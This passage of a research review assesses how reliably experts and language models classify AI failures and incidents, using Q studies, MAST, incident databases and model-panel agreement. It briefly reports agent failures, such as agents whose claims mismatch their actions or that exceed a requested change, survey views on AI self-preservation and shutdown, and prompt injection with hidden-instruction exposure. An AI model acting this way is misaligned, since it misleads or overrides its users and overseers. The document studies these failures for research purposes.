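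Spruijt and colleagues conclude that part of the controversy is about values and roles. Part of it may also be about facts. On a five-point scale, early warners gave an average of 3.5 to the statement that the health risks are highly uncertain, and pro-science experts gave it 1.9. Spruijt and colleagues accept that their study can't establish whether seeing more uncertainty makes experts cautious or being cautious makes them see more uncertainty.

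### The nearest evidence on AI experts

Nobody seems to have published a Q study of AI safety researchers, though people who use the method are interested in AI. Of the 55 presentations listed for the Q Conference (2026), 11 are about AI. Their subjects include students, school administrators, news audiences and music fans, but no AI safety researchers. *Typology of civil engineers' mental model about artificial intelligence* applies the method to engineers.

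The closest substitute is a conventional survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 (about 10%) responded. On a five-point scale, they rated nine statements, such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" and "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field reports that AI experts cluster into two viewpoints. In the first, AI is a controllable tool and catastrophic risks are overstated, while in the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation.

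Field identified these two viewpoints by correlating statements, whereas a Q study correlates experts. Experts who agreed with one "tool" statement tended to agree with the others, but that doesn't show that they form two groups. The same correlations would appear if the experts were spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to worried. The five statements that define the viewpoints have standard deviations between 1.03 and 1.32. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would give 2, so the respondents weren't divided between the extremes, though there could be groups with milder views.

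The survey also provides little evidence about safety researchers, who made up 9.3% of the respondents. Their average ratings in the published table are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Those few did stand out, giving an average of 1.29 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 2.93 for academics. There is only weak evidence for Field's suspicion that some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means such as self-preservation, correlates at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

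Field's method of writing statements would be useful in a real Q study. First, a language model extracted the main objections and counterarguments from transcripts of 42 interviews with AI experts. The nine resulting statements are about whether AI is dangerous, so a study of taxonomies would need to search the sources again for what people say about categories.

### What the critics object to

In *Overly ambitious*, Kampen and Tamás (2014) reviewed the theory and practice of Q methodology and concluded that it neither delivers the insight into subjectivity that it promises nor deals adequately with threats to its more modest claims. In *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014) replied that the critique was full of errors and compared the critics' resistance to understanding with the Medicis' attitude to Galileo. The method can still be useful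 for testing a taxonomy. That requires only a fair way of checking whether sorters form distinct groups, not a science of subjectivity, so the practical objections matter more than the one about subjectivity.

**The researchers choose the statements.** A Q study can't reveal views on anything its statements leave out. In the worked example, statements 3 and 6 contribute 18 of the 34 points between A and C. Without them, the correlation between A's and C's remaining scores is −0.16 instead of −0.42, so much of the dispute disappears. A researcher who regards victims as irrelevant to classification might not think to include statement 3. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking statements from people on every side, keeping the original wording where possible, and publishing the whole concourse so that others can see which statements were left out. Churruca and colleagues reviewed 289 Q studies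 in healthcare and found that a number of them didn't properly explain where their statements came from or how the analysis was done.

The grid forces people to rank. An expert who agrees with all nine statements still has to put one of them at −2. Another expert who rejects all nine, but in the same order, would produce an identical ranking, and the correlation between the two would be 1. Forced choices are usually defended as a way to reveal priorities, since nobody can call everything important. That is reasonable for taxonomies, because building one also requires choosing between principles. But the organisers should ask each person where on the grid their agreement stops, and shouldn't report −2 as disagreement without checking.

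Q researchers accept small samples because they want to discover which viewpoints exist, not how many people hold them. Spruijt and colleagues found 13 early warners among 32 participants, but this doesn't mean that about 40% of experts in the field are early warners. A small sample can also miss a viewpoint. If one expert in 20 holds a view and the researchers require three people to define a factor, a random sample of 40 has only about a 32% chance of including enough of them. Q researchers therefore pick participants deliberately, but they can only seek out people whose views they already suspect exist. Some participants may not fit any of the viewpoints found. *The Role of Multistakeholder Platforms in Environmental Governance*, for example, bases its three factors on 25 of 42 rankings. Anyone testing a taxonomy should report how many people were left over, because a large number is a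 sign of scattered disagreement.

**The rotation can change the answer.** Manual rotation relies openly on the researcher's judgment, but automatic rotation involves a choice as well. In *Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis*, Akhtar-Danesh (2023) analysed the same rankings in several ways. The first data set had 40 people's views on legalising marijuana, and the second had 33 parents' views on childhood obesity. These are the numbers of people who loaded on the first factor, or on its closest match after rotation, using principal components:

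| Data set | No rotation | Varimax | Quartimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marijuana (40 people) | 22 | 13 | 20 |
| Childhood obesity (33 people) | 29 | 17 | 28 |

Varimax spreads people over several factors of similar size, so it can't produce one general viewpoint even if nearly everybody shares one. Quartimax tends to produce a general viewpoint even if there isn't one. The parents would seem to largely agree if we saw only the unrotated or quartimax results, but to be split into camps if we saw only the varimax results. A taxonomy's author wants to know whether experts agree or are split, so the usual choice of varimax alone is a poor one.

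Akhtar-Danesh notes that different rotations tend to agree when the pattern of correlations is fairly clear. A study of AI risk should therefore use at least one rotation of each kind and also examine the correlations between individual experts, which rotation cannot change. If most pairs of experts correlate well above zero, they share a general view, regardless of the varimax result. Any camps should stand out in these correlations, as they do when analysts compare open sorts pair by pair.

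## How consistently do people apply existing taxonomies of AI failures and incidents?

Most of the evidence on consistency comes from annotators, not from card sorts or Q studies. Annotators label cases using a codebook of definitions and rules for borderline cases, and have usually practised on other cases first. This is an easier test than a sort by outsiders who see only the definitions, so if trained annotators can't agree, outsiders are unlikely to do better. Agreement among annotators, however, may be due to their training, which most users of a published taxonomy will never get.

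### MAST and its successors

Much of the recent work is about AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as web browsers. In a multi-agent system, several agents share a task, and the log of their messages and actions is called a trace. Cemri and colleagues (2025) used traces to build the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST. With six expert annotators, they studied seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers poor specification and includes "step repetition", the second covers misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification, and the third covers failures to check the result.

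Cemri and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is very high, but only after refining the taxonomy through a series of agreement studies. The *SoK* team's best score also came after repeated revisions.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give some idea of how MAST works in other hands. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. Instead of using all 14 modes, they condensed six of them into four categories. Three annotators with backgrounds in software engineering practised on labelled examples, then independently gave each failure as many of the categories as applied. Fleiss' kappa for whether a category was present varied a lot:

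- **unresolved runtime condition**, where the system carries on despite an error or missing access: 0.72;
- **task-constraint violation**, where it breaks an explicit requirement: 0.70;
- **plan-action-outcome inconsistency**, where what it does or finds doesn't match what it planned or claimed: 0.69;
- **repeated or stalled progress**, where it goes over the same ground with the task unfinished: 0.37.

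All three annotators chose the same combination of categories for 52% of the failures, and kappa for the exact combination was 0.57. Exact agreement is hard to reach when a failure has nearly three categories on average, but the mean of the four separate kappas was still only 0.62. That is well below MAST's 0.88, although these annotators had far fewer categories to learn.

A fourth annotator then read every trace and the three sets of labels before deciding on the final version, and could overrule a unanimous answer. This annotator added "repeated or stalled progress" to 86 failures where none of the other three had applied it, which is 30% of the 288 failures that now carry the label. The published kappa and raw agreement imply that the first three annotators applied it to about 21% of failures on average, compared with 54% in the final dataset. The label therefore depends heavily on one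 person's idea of stalling, and the coefficients don't measure how much another adjudicator would have agreed.

Luan and colleagues also had annotators pick one primary category per failure, but at least one of the published figures seems to be wrong. The reported 90% raw agreement and kappa of 0.62 are possible together only if about 85% of the annotators' primary labels fell into a single category. The largest category has only 38% of the final labels, and the adjudicator changed too few of the original annotations to bring its share down that far.

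*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used all 14 MAST modes to classify failed runs and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the primary mode. It compares this figure with the agreement between MAST's language-model annotator and human experts, so the figure probably doesn't measure agreement between two people. It also cautions that several modes can't occur unless agents communicate. Kappa depends on the mix of categories, which can therefore differ greatly between two decks of failures just because one system's agents communicate more.

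### A pilot, a rewritten codebook and a newcomer

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) cover both single agents and groups of agents. They collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers report and fix software faults. Each failure gets four labels: who or what was responsible (the agent, something outside it, or both), one of 65 types of failure, the stage of the work, and the capability involved.

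In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which Li and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguous borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer distinctions. They refined the codebook and its boundary rules. One rule puts a bad choice of tool under planning if the agent made it in its plan, but puts a malformed request to the right tool under execution. They then froze the protocol. A second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science practised on separate cases, then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from the literature without seeing the original labels. Kappa between the two sets of labels ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for the GitHub failures and from 0.61 to 0.79 for the literature failures.

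This is a better test than most because the definitions were fixed and the annotator was new to the cases, but it involved only one such annotator. The rise from the pilot can't be credited to the new rules alone, since the cases were different and the annotator had had practice.

Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types with MAST's 14 modes to see how many of their failures MAST could describe. They found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, which isn't a serious criticism because MAST was designed for multi-agent systems. But when they inspected 50 randomly chosen failures individually, they judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, compared with 33 of the same 50 when they matched by type. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of about 0.32. So even whether a failure fits a taxonomy at all can depend on the method used to judge it, and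 an agreement study that includes only cases known to fit will miss this.

### Doctors and programmers

In medical multi-agent systems, AI agents play different specialists who discuss a patient and settle on an answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, describe ten ways these discussions fail. For example, an agent may describe something that isn't in the scan, repeat its first opinion without rechecking the evidence, or give extra weight to another agent's title. A language model proposed labels for the failures in 720 logs, and two clinical experts consolidated these into a codebook. Two clinical experts then labelled 360 more logs without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.76 across the ten types of failure, and they reported no failures outside the codebook. Zhu and colleagues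 describe both pairs of experts in the same words, so the two pairs may be the same people.

Zhu and colleagues later recruited six clinical experts, who were trained in the definitions but saw only the context needed to judge a single step of a discussion. Three of them judged each of 400 steps, answering yes or no to whether a particular failure had occurred. This time their agreement averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63. The researchers had balanced the sample by choosing, for every failure mode, 20 steps that an automated auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. Balancing a sample usually raises kappa, and the failures are far from balanced in ordinary cases. The auditor found that agents repeated their initial views in 98% of those cases but suppressed a correct minority view in only 5%. The new annotators may therefore have understood the categories less uniformly than the original pair,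 or a single step may be harder to judge than a whole log.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "misalignment" in a more everyday sense than alignment researchers do, to mean any breakdown that a programmer visibly corrects or objects to. In one episode, a programmer wanted a minimal database change to let one column contain empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration. Tang and colleagues extracted 16,118 episodes from 20,574 real sessions. Two annotators checked whether 200 of the episodes were genuine misalignment and disagreed on six. Agreement was lower when two researchers classified 100 episodes on six questions, such as what form the misalignment took and what caused it. Their answers matched 78% of the time on average.

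That figure is raw agreement, so it can't be compared with the medical study's kappa of 0.76. Tang and colleagues chose raw agreement to avoid the kappa paradox, but publishing both figures would have been more useful.

Their episodes also resemble cards written by a single author, because a language model extracted each one as a short record with a name, a description and quotations from the session. If the description already interpreted the quarrel, the two researchers may have agreed partly because they read the same interpretation. Labelling some episodes directly from the original sessions would show how much this affects agreement.

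### How much of the agreement comes from outsiders?

| Study | Cases | Annotators | Outsiders? | Agreement | Before or after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Traces drawn from over 200 tasks | Team of six experts | No | Kappa 0.88 | After revising the taxonomy |
| Luan and colleagues | 536 agent failures | Three software engineers, trained | To MAST, yes | Kappa 0.57 for the full set of categories, 0.37 to 0.72 for single ones | Before |
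| Li and colleagues, GitHub | 150 failures | A trained newcomer against the original labels | One of the two | Kappa 0.65 to 0.71 | Before |
| Li and colleagues, literature | 80 failures | The same | One of the two | Kappa 0.61 to 0.79 | Before |
| Zhu and colleagues, whole logs | 360 medical discussions | Two clinical experts, trained | Perhaps not | Mean kappa 0.76 | Before |
| Zhu and colleagues, single steps | 400 steps | Three of six clinical experts per step, trained | Probably | Mean kappa 0.63 | Before |
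| Tang and colleagues | 100 episodes | Two researchers | Probably not | 78% raw agreement | Before |

The highest kappa came from a team that was still developing its own taxonomy. In two other studies, three trained people who were at least somewhat independent of the taxonomy's authors judged every case, and the average kappa for single categories was 0.62 in one and 0.63 in the other. The two studies otherwise have little in common, so the match is partly luck. Still, when a taxonomy's own team reports a kappa of 0.8 or 0.9, other trained annotators would probably reach something closer to 0.6. None of the studies shows how consistently untrained outsiders would apply a taxonomy using only its definitions.

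Even a perfect score from an outsider can prove little. If an engineer from another company labels 20 cases and matches the authors every time, kappa is 1. But an engineer who would agree with the authors on only 86% of all cases would still match them on all 20 about 5% of the time. With 14 failure modes, 20 cases are also too few to test most modes more than once or twice, and the rare ones may not come up at all. One engineer's labels also can't show how much outsiders differ from each other, and someone else might read "step repetition" quite differently.

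The score would prove even less if the authors had picked 20 clear examples.

### Incidents and harms

People who classify agent failures can at least read a trace, but those who classify AI incidents in the wider world mostly work from press reports and legal allegations and may not be able to find out what the system did.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe what happened when people applied two taxonomies to it. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies harms and had been applied to 214 incidents at the time. It separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms.

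One of the CSET taxonomy's main purposes was to reduce variation between annotators. Its developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures, and added questions about the circumstances of each harm to keep annotators focused on the essentials. The variation shrank but didn't disappear. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining variation partly to differences in annotators' cultural and personal experience. If they are right, annotators with similar backgrounds will agree more than an international group using the same taxonomy, and further revisions may not remove that difference.

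Annotators had particular trouble with intangible harms because they often couldn't tell whether a harm had definitely happened or only might have. For example, two annotators could both accept the allegation that YouTube's algorithm disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election, but disagree over whether this harmed anyone.

Before people classify incidents, they can disagree about when an incident began and ended, or how many incidents there were. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. Editors also have to decide whether this was one incident or a separate one for each family. Kappa is calculated from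 a fixed list of cases, so it doesn't measure this kind of disagreement, although the number of incidents in each category could change enormously depending on what editors decide. The same problem arises in a milder form with agent failures. Li and colleagues got their 1,196 GitHub failures from 467 reports and proposed fixes, after a language model split the reports into single faults and people checked the divisions.

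The other taxonomy that Paeth and colleagues discuss, Goals, Methods, and Failures, is used to identify the technical causes of an incident. Annotators record whether each label is known or only potential, along with the relevant text and their reasons. Recording these details would also help agreement studies. When one annotator marks a cause as known and another marks it as potential, they disagree about the evidence, not about the meaning of the category. An ordinary agreement coefficient would either ignore this difference or treat it as complete disagreement. The taxonomy is less helpful for a malicious deepfake made with software that worked properly, because there is no technical failure to classify.

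*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy with nine main categories and 69 subcategories. A working group of more than 25 volunteers developed it, drawing on over 1,500 incidents and issues in a public repository. Members annotated entries with a purpose-built tool, compared their answers to find entries they had classified differently, and adjusted the taxonomy week by week to increase consensus.

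That seems an excellent way to find bad definitions, but it can't also test the finished taxonomy, because the annotators wrote it. The group picked some entries at random and others because they clearly differed from each other. Clearly different cases are the easiest to tell apart, so the second set would do little to reveal overlapping categories. Abercrombie and colleagues want the general public to be able to use the taxonomy, and members of the public did review it, but reviewing a definition is much easier than applying it. A closed sort with people who had never attended the group's meetings would be a natural next step.

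In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) developed a taxonomy of AI security incidents. They interviewed twelve specialists about what they wanted in an incident report, then tested drafts on single incidents and on an entire database. The taxonomy describes an incident separately from the weakness that made it possible, because one weakness can lead to many incidents. It has become the basis of a European industry standard. In the tests, different coders consistently identified similar topics. This is encouraging, but it is a looser standard than choosing the same category.

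Two of the specialists who gave detailed feedback on the taxonomy later became authors. Their involvement probably improved it, but it also meant they could no longer test it independently. In a field with few experts, a taxonomy's authors would do well to reserve some as testers at the start and show them nothing until the definitions are final.

### Are events easier to classify than causes?

The evidence is mixed on whether people agree most about what happened in an incident, less about why it happened, and least about what anyone intended. If they do, defining categories by observable events could improve agreement.

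Tang and colleagues offer the best comparison between symptoms and causes, because the same two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes for both. Each list had seven main categories, and an episode could fall into more than one. The researchers chose identical symptoms for 79% of episodes but identical causes for only 65%. A rough 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 26 percentage points, so the gap may be real but small.

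The researchers agreed even more often, 92% of the time, about whether an episode had been resolved. This is weaker support for sticking to observable events than it looks, because only about 9% of episodes in the full dataset were visibly resolved. If the question had two possible answers, people answering at random in those proportions would have agreed 83% of the time, so 92% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.53. The 65% agreement on causes would give the same kappa if chance agreement there were 26%, which is quite possible with several categories to choose from. The large gap in agreement between the two questions could therefore be mostly due to how common each answer is.

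Luan and colleagues' results don't fully fit the simple idea that people agree more on what is easier to observe. Of the four categories, "repeated or stalled progress" sounds the most observable, but it had by far the lowest agreement. Annotators did agree well (a kappa of 0.81) on whether the failure first appeared in an agent's action, a tool call, the tool's response or the final answer.

The codebook helps to explain why. Loading the same page twice counts as repetition only if the trace had already established that the agent's plan couldn't succeed. One justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry with new information. The annotator therefore has to decide what the agent should have realised, and when. For "plan-action-outcome inconsistency", the annotator can usually compare the plan, the action and the outcome directly because all three are in the trace, even though the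 label sounds more open to interpretation.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), another study of multi-agent systems, has a similar result. Four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded their claims. An agent failed to do so if, for example, it stated a count that nobody had confirmed. Fleiss' kappa was just 0.40. The experts had to notice that something was missing from what the agents wrote and decide that it should have been there.

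Of Li and colleagues' four labels, responsibility had the highest kappa in both sets of failures, 0.71 on GitHub and 0.79 in the literature, even though it sounds like something people would dispute. The type of failure had kappas of 0.65 and 0.72. Agreement on responsibility was higher partly because the label was nearly a choice between two answers, since only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures counted as mixed, whereas there were 65 types of failure.

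The order also depends on the measure. If the 150 GitHub failures had the same mix as the whole collection, the annotators agreed on the stage for about 88% of them, on responsibility for about 85% and on the type for about 69%. Responsibility has a slightly higher kappa than stage only because more than three quarters of the failures occurred at one stage, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

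Causes may also be unusually easy to identify in GitHub reports, which often include error logs and the eventual fix. If the fix was to update the address of an outside service, for example, it also reveals the cause. Newspaper stories about chatbots rarely include such details.

The medical study should provide another test, but its text conflicts with its kappas. Zhu and colleagues write that their clinicians agreed relatively poorly about invented facts and about agents that failed to use specialist knowledge, both of which require a judgement about content. But they report kappas of 0.72 and 0.71 for these, above the overall average of 0.63. If the kappas are right, these two judgements were among the easier ones, since the other eight failure modes averaged 0.61.

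Whether the record contains every fact needed to apply the definition may predict agreement better than observability does. Annotators can agree on a cause if the log shows it, and can disagree on an event if the definition also requires them to know what a competent agent would have done. If so, annotators should usually agree more about an incident's harms than its causes, because a report usually describes the injury, but its writer often has to guess at the cause. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the developer cannot obtain some of the missing facts, for example if someone has destroyed the logs. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

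When facts are missing, annotators can still agree on the wrong classification. Those who read only the first reports of the Uber crash might all have wrongly blamed the car's vision system. They would have classified the harm correctly, because every report included the pedestrian's death.

None of these figures measures agreement on whether somebody wanted the harm, which separates misuse from accident. Tang and colleagues' symptoms include misreading what the programmer wanted, but they deliberately limited their study to wishes that programmers revealed by objecting. Bieringer and colleagues distinguish security incidents from unethical uses of AI by whether there was an attacker. A coder can often infer from the nature of the event whether there was an attacker, but not whether an engineer who switched off a safety feature foresaw a death.

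A fairer test would give the same annotators about 40 incidents that official investigators have since explained. For each incident, they would say what happened, what caused it and whether anyone wanted the harm, choosing from the same number of answers to each question. A random half of the annotators would see only the first week's press reports, and the other half would also see the investigators' findings. If the findings greatly improved agreement on causes, incident databases would need better reports more than better definitions. If annotators who saw the findings still disagreed about whether anyone wanted the harm, the difficulty would be closer to the one Krueger raised, that people's intentions are often too incomplete to settle the matter.

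## Can language models replace expert sorters?

Every test described so far takes up experts' time. An expert might sort 25 cards, but probably won't return next week to sort them again with one sentence changed. For little money, a language model can sort thousands of cases, repeat the sort with reworded definitions, and try ten rival taxonomies on the same cases. Some teams already use models to apply a taxonomy in bulk. MAST, for example, does this with a language-model annotator. Models might also be useful for testing taxonomies.

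*Card Sorting Simulator* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025) compared four models from early 2025 with human sorters. The models were given the cards from 28 open sorts that practitioners had run with 1,399 people, mostly for websites and software. When each model was asked for a single set of groups, the adjusted Rand index between its groups and the clustered human sorts averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. To match the human groups, a model would have had to move 10 to 12 cards, in sorts with a median of 34 cards. Agreement was lower with large decks and technical labels, both of which are likely in a sort of AI failures.

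Kuric and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to simulate each participant separately. The results were mostly noise, except in five studies where every simulated participant produced exactly the same sort. Newer models would probably form better groups, but a test of a taxonomy also needs to show how people differ, and the simulation reproduced little of that variety. Kuric and colleagues recommend using models for quick preliminary feedback, not as a replacement for people.

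### A model that agrees with both annotators

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of how companies, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. It has 32 subcategories, 23 of them from an earlier taxonomy. GPT-5-mini read one news article for each of 9,705 database entries, listed the actions that followed the incident, and drafted categories from those lists. The researchers used these draft categories to add the other nine subcategories. GPT-5-mini then gave up to five labels to each of 6,893 entries.

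Two annotators labelled 300 of these entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The model agreed more closely with each annotator than the annotators did with each other. The pooled Jaccard index was 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each annotator, and 0.66 between the annotators. Kappa was 0.84 and 0.88 with the model, and 0.76 between the annotators. The published counts imply an even closer match. The model gave 1,100 labels, including at least 900 of the 931 that both annotators chose and at most 31 that neither chose.

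This is good evidence that the model can replace these annotators for counting common responses, but it doesn't show that the model is a better judge than they are. If two people each give the usual answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions and depart from it independently on the rest, they agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the questions. A third sorter who always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them on 80%, even if the usual answer is wrong.

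The annotators were also not fully independent of the model. They read GPT-5-mini's lists of actions instead of the articles, so the same model wrote the cards and sorted them. A different model compared 375 of the listed actions with the articles and judged 87% faithful. Most of the others left out a hedge or an attribution, which could easily make an alleged response look like a confirmed one. The researchers had also revised the labelling prompt until they agreed with its output. They credit two of their co-authors with validation, so the annotators may have been people who had approved the prompt.

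The model and the annotators worked from the same prompt, which listed the names of the subcategories but not their definitions or the rules for borderline cases. The test therefore measured how consistently people and the model interpret the names, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has yet tested the definitions.

### Which security risks do models confuse?

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared expert opinion with the incident record, using 20 candidate risks. Three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) classified 6,639 incidents. For the best two categories, human checks suggested that 93% of the models' labels were right. These were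 the main confusions:

| Category | Confused with | Share of labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (attacks on the numerical form in which a system stores text) | Data and model poisoning | 13% |
| Hidden context exposure | Prompt injection | 31% |
| Cross-modal safety bypass | Misinformation, weaponized LLM abuse | 44% |

The second confusion arises because attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, so one incident can involve both. In the third row, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits all three categories, because one describes the content, another the purpose and the third the medium. Sharper definitions won't help much if sorters still have to choose one category. The taxonomy could instead record the three properties separately.

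The models were useful here because they identified overlaps that a reader can confirm from the definitions. The percentages are harder to interpret because a category's rarity alone can lower them, as it lowers kappa. If 10 of 1,000 incidents belong to a category, and a model finds nine of them but wrongly adds 60 others, only 13% of the incidents it puts in the category belong there.

The project's author also did most of the human checking, labelling 1,200 incidents blind and then looking at the models' votes before making a final decision. The blind label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final decision overruled the consensus on only 553 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer about 350 times. Those switches may often have been correct, but they make the final labels partly dependent on the models they are meant to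 check. Lambros and Wilson attribute the high rate of disagreement to ambiguous categories. With only one reviewer, though, errors by the models or the reviewer could equally explain it.

Classification against the same taxonomy reproduced only 26% of the labels on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected. It is also unclear how well the models recognised incidents that fit no category, because Lambros and Wilson report that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope, but later write that the classifier never predicts "out of scope".

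### From 107 labels to eight themes

A model can also label cases without being given any categories, which resembles an open sort. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a model to find and classify mentions of AI risk in 9,821 annual reports from UK companies. They had devised ten risk categories and, to check whether they had missed any, gave the model 100 passages that mention AI risk and told it to invent its own labels. It succeeded with 96 and produced 107 distinct labels, many of them near-duplicates such as "ai_fraud_exposure" and "genai_fraud_risk".

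The labels were then merged by hand into eight themes. Six match the fixed categories directly. The other two, data governance and model ethics, have no exact counterpart, but Jaworski and Sutton place them closest to "regulatory/compliance" and "reputational/ethical". They conclude that no theme fell outside their taxonomy.

This is weak support for the taxonomy, because the model only supplied names, and people decided which names meant the same thing. In a real open sort, the sorters group the cards themselves. Jaworski and Sutton give no rule for matching the names, and someone with the ten categories in mind will tend to find them again. Someone with a different taxonomy might have kept data governance as a separate category and reported a gap. The clustering used for open sorts also involves choices, but it applies the same rule to every pair of cards.

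The results suggest that the merging mattered. Four of the ten categories never emerged as themes, including "operational/technical", which covers unreliable AI outputs. Yet when the model used the fixed categories, it found operational/technical risk in 24.2% of all reports from 2025, more than half of those that mentioned any AI risk. At least some of the 96 passages therefore probably concerned it. Whoever merged the labels may have put some of these cases under another theme, such as model ethics.

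A better version would take little work. Several people who have never seen the ten categories could each group the 107 labels, and the adjusted Rand index between their groupings would show how much the groups depend on who made them. More human labels for comparison would also help. On the fixed risk categories, the model's average Jaccard index with the human reference labels was only 0.33, and those labels came from a single annotator.

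### How many votes is a panel of models worth?

When three models from different companies put the same incident in the same category, their agreement may be worth fewer than three independent votes, because models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. The earlier correction for several placements by one sorter applies here too, so *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth roughly *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes.

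*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Worth in independent votes |
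|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven companies (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

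Better models don't seem to solve the problem. The three models in the last row were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much, since the two models in each of Kohli's three most similar pairs came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern with two kinds of automated judge, which agreed with each other more than with human labels.

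Rewording the instructions is no substitute for adding sorters. When Kohli rephrased the question or reversed the order of the answers, the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Repeating a sort with different wording is, however, a good way to find out whether the wording matters.

All these figures depend on an answer key, which a disputed taxonomy doesn't have. If every model put the Uber crash under "accident", nobody could tell from their answers whether the definition was clear or the models had all learned from the same early news stories.

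### Has the model already read the taxonomy?

A model may recognise a case and label it correctly without using the definition, as an alignment researcher might with the CoinRun card. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests given to models, warns that models may have seen the test items in training, which can inflate their scores.

Testing a model on unpublished items avoids the problem that it may have seen them in training. In *The use of GPT-4o and Other Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o sorted items from a questionnaire that was not yet in print, and an average of four out of eight matched the questionnaire's theory. The low score can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone, because GPT-4o had no definitions of the 17 categories and is now an old model.

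Taxonomy authors can check whether a model is sorting from memory by swapping the names of two categories but not their definitions. If the model still files CoinRun under "inner" when that name has the definition of outer misalignment, it is relying on its training data. They can also test the model on incidents that happened after its training data ends.

### What models can do now, and what would justify more

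The evidence supports using models to pilot cards. A model can sort both writing teams' decks before any expert sees them, and if it puts a card in different categories depending on the phrasing, the card probably needs rewriting. A model can also replace the outsiders who check for verbal cues by sorting the cards from the category names alone.

Models can also suggest which categories overlap, as they did for OWASP. People need to check those suggestions, because the items that Kohli's models disagreed on were only loosely related to the items that humans disagreed on (a correlation of 0.30). Models may also miss overlaps that confuse experts.

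Statistical tests can assess whether a model can replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) allows replacement if the model does better than at least half of the human annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks that agreement in a mixed panel of people and models is not appreciably lower than in an all-human one. About 100 items are often enough, and different people can label different items. Neither test measures whether the categories are good, and *AltRA-Test* can't detect errors that the model shares with the humans. Passing *AltRA-Test* is also very weak evidence for replacement if the humans hardly agree with each other.

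For a taxonomy of AI risk, the humans in such a test should be outside experts. For example, 20 alignment researchers and 20 AI ethicists could each sort 25 cards from a deck of 100, giving ten judgements per card. People would write the cards, using recent incidents, and the organisers would finalise the model's prompt before seeing any results. The model should agree with the experts in each community about as well as they agree among themselves. It should also predict which cards divide them, because a model that gives only the majority's answer would hide the disagreements the sort is meant to find.

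A model that passed on several different taxonomies could reasonably replace experts in the intermediate rounds, in which authors revise their definitions and repeat the sorting. Authors would then need experts only for the final round.

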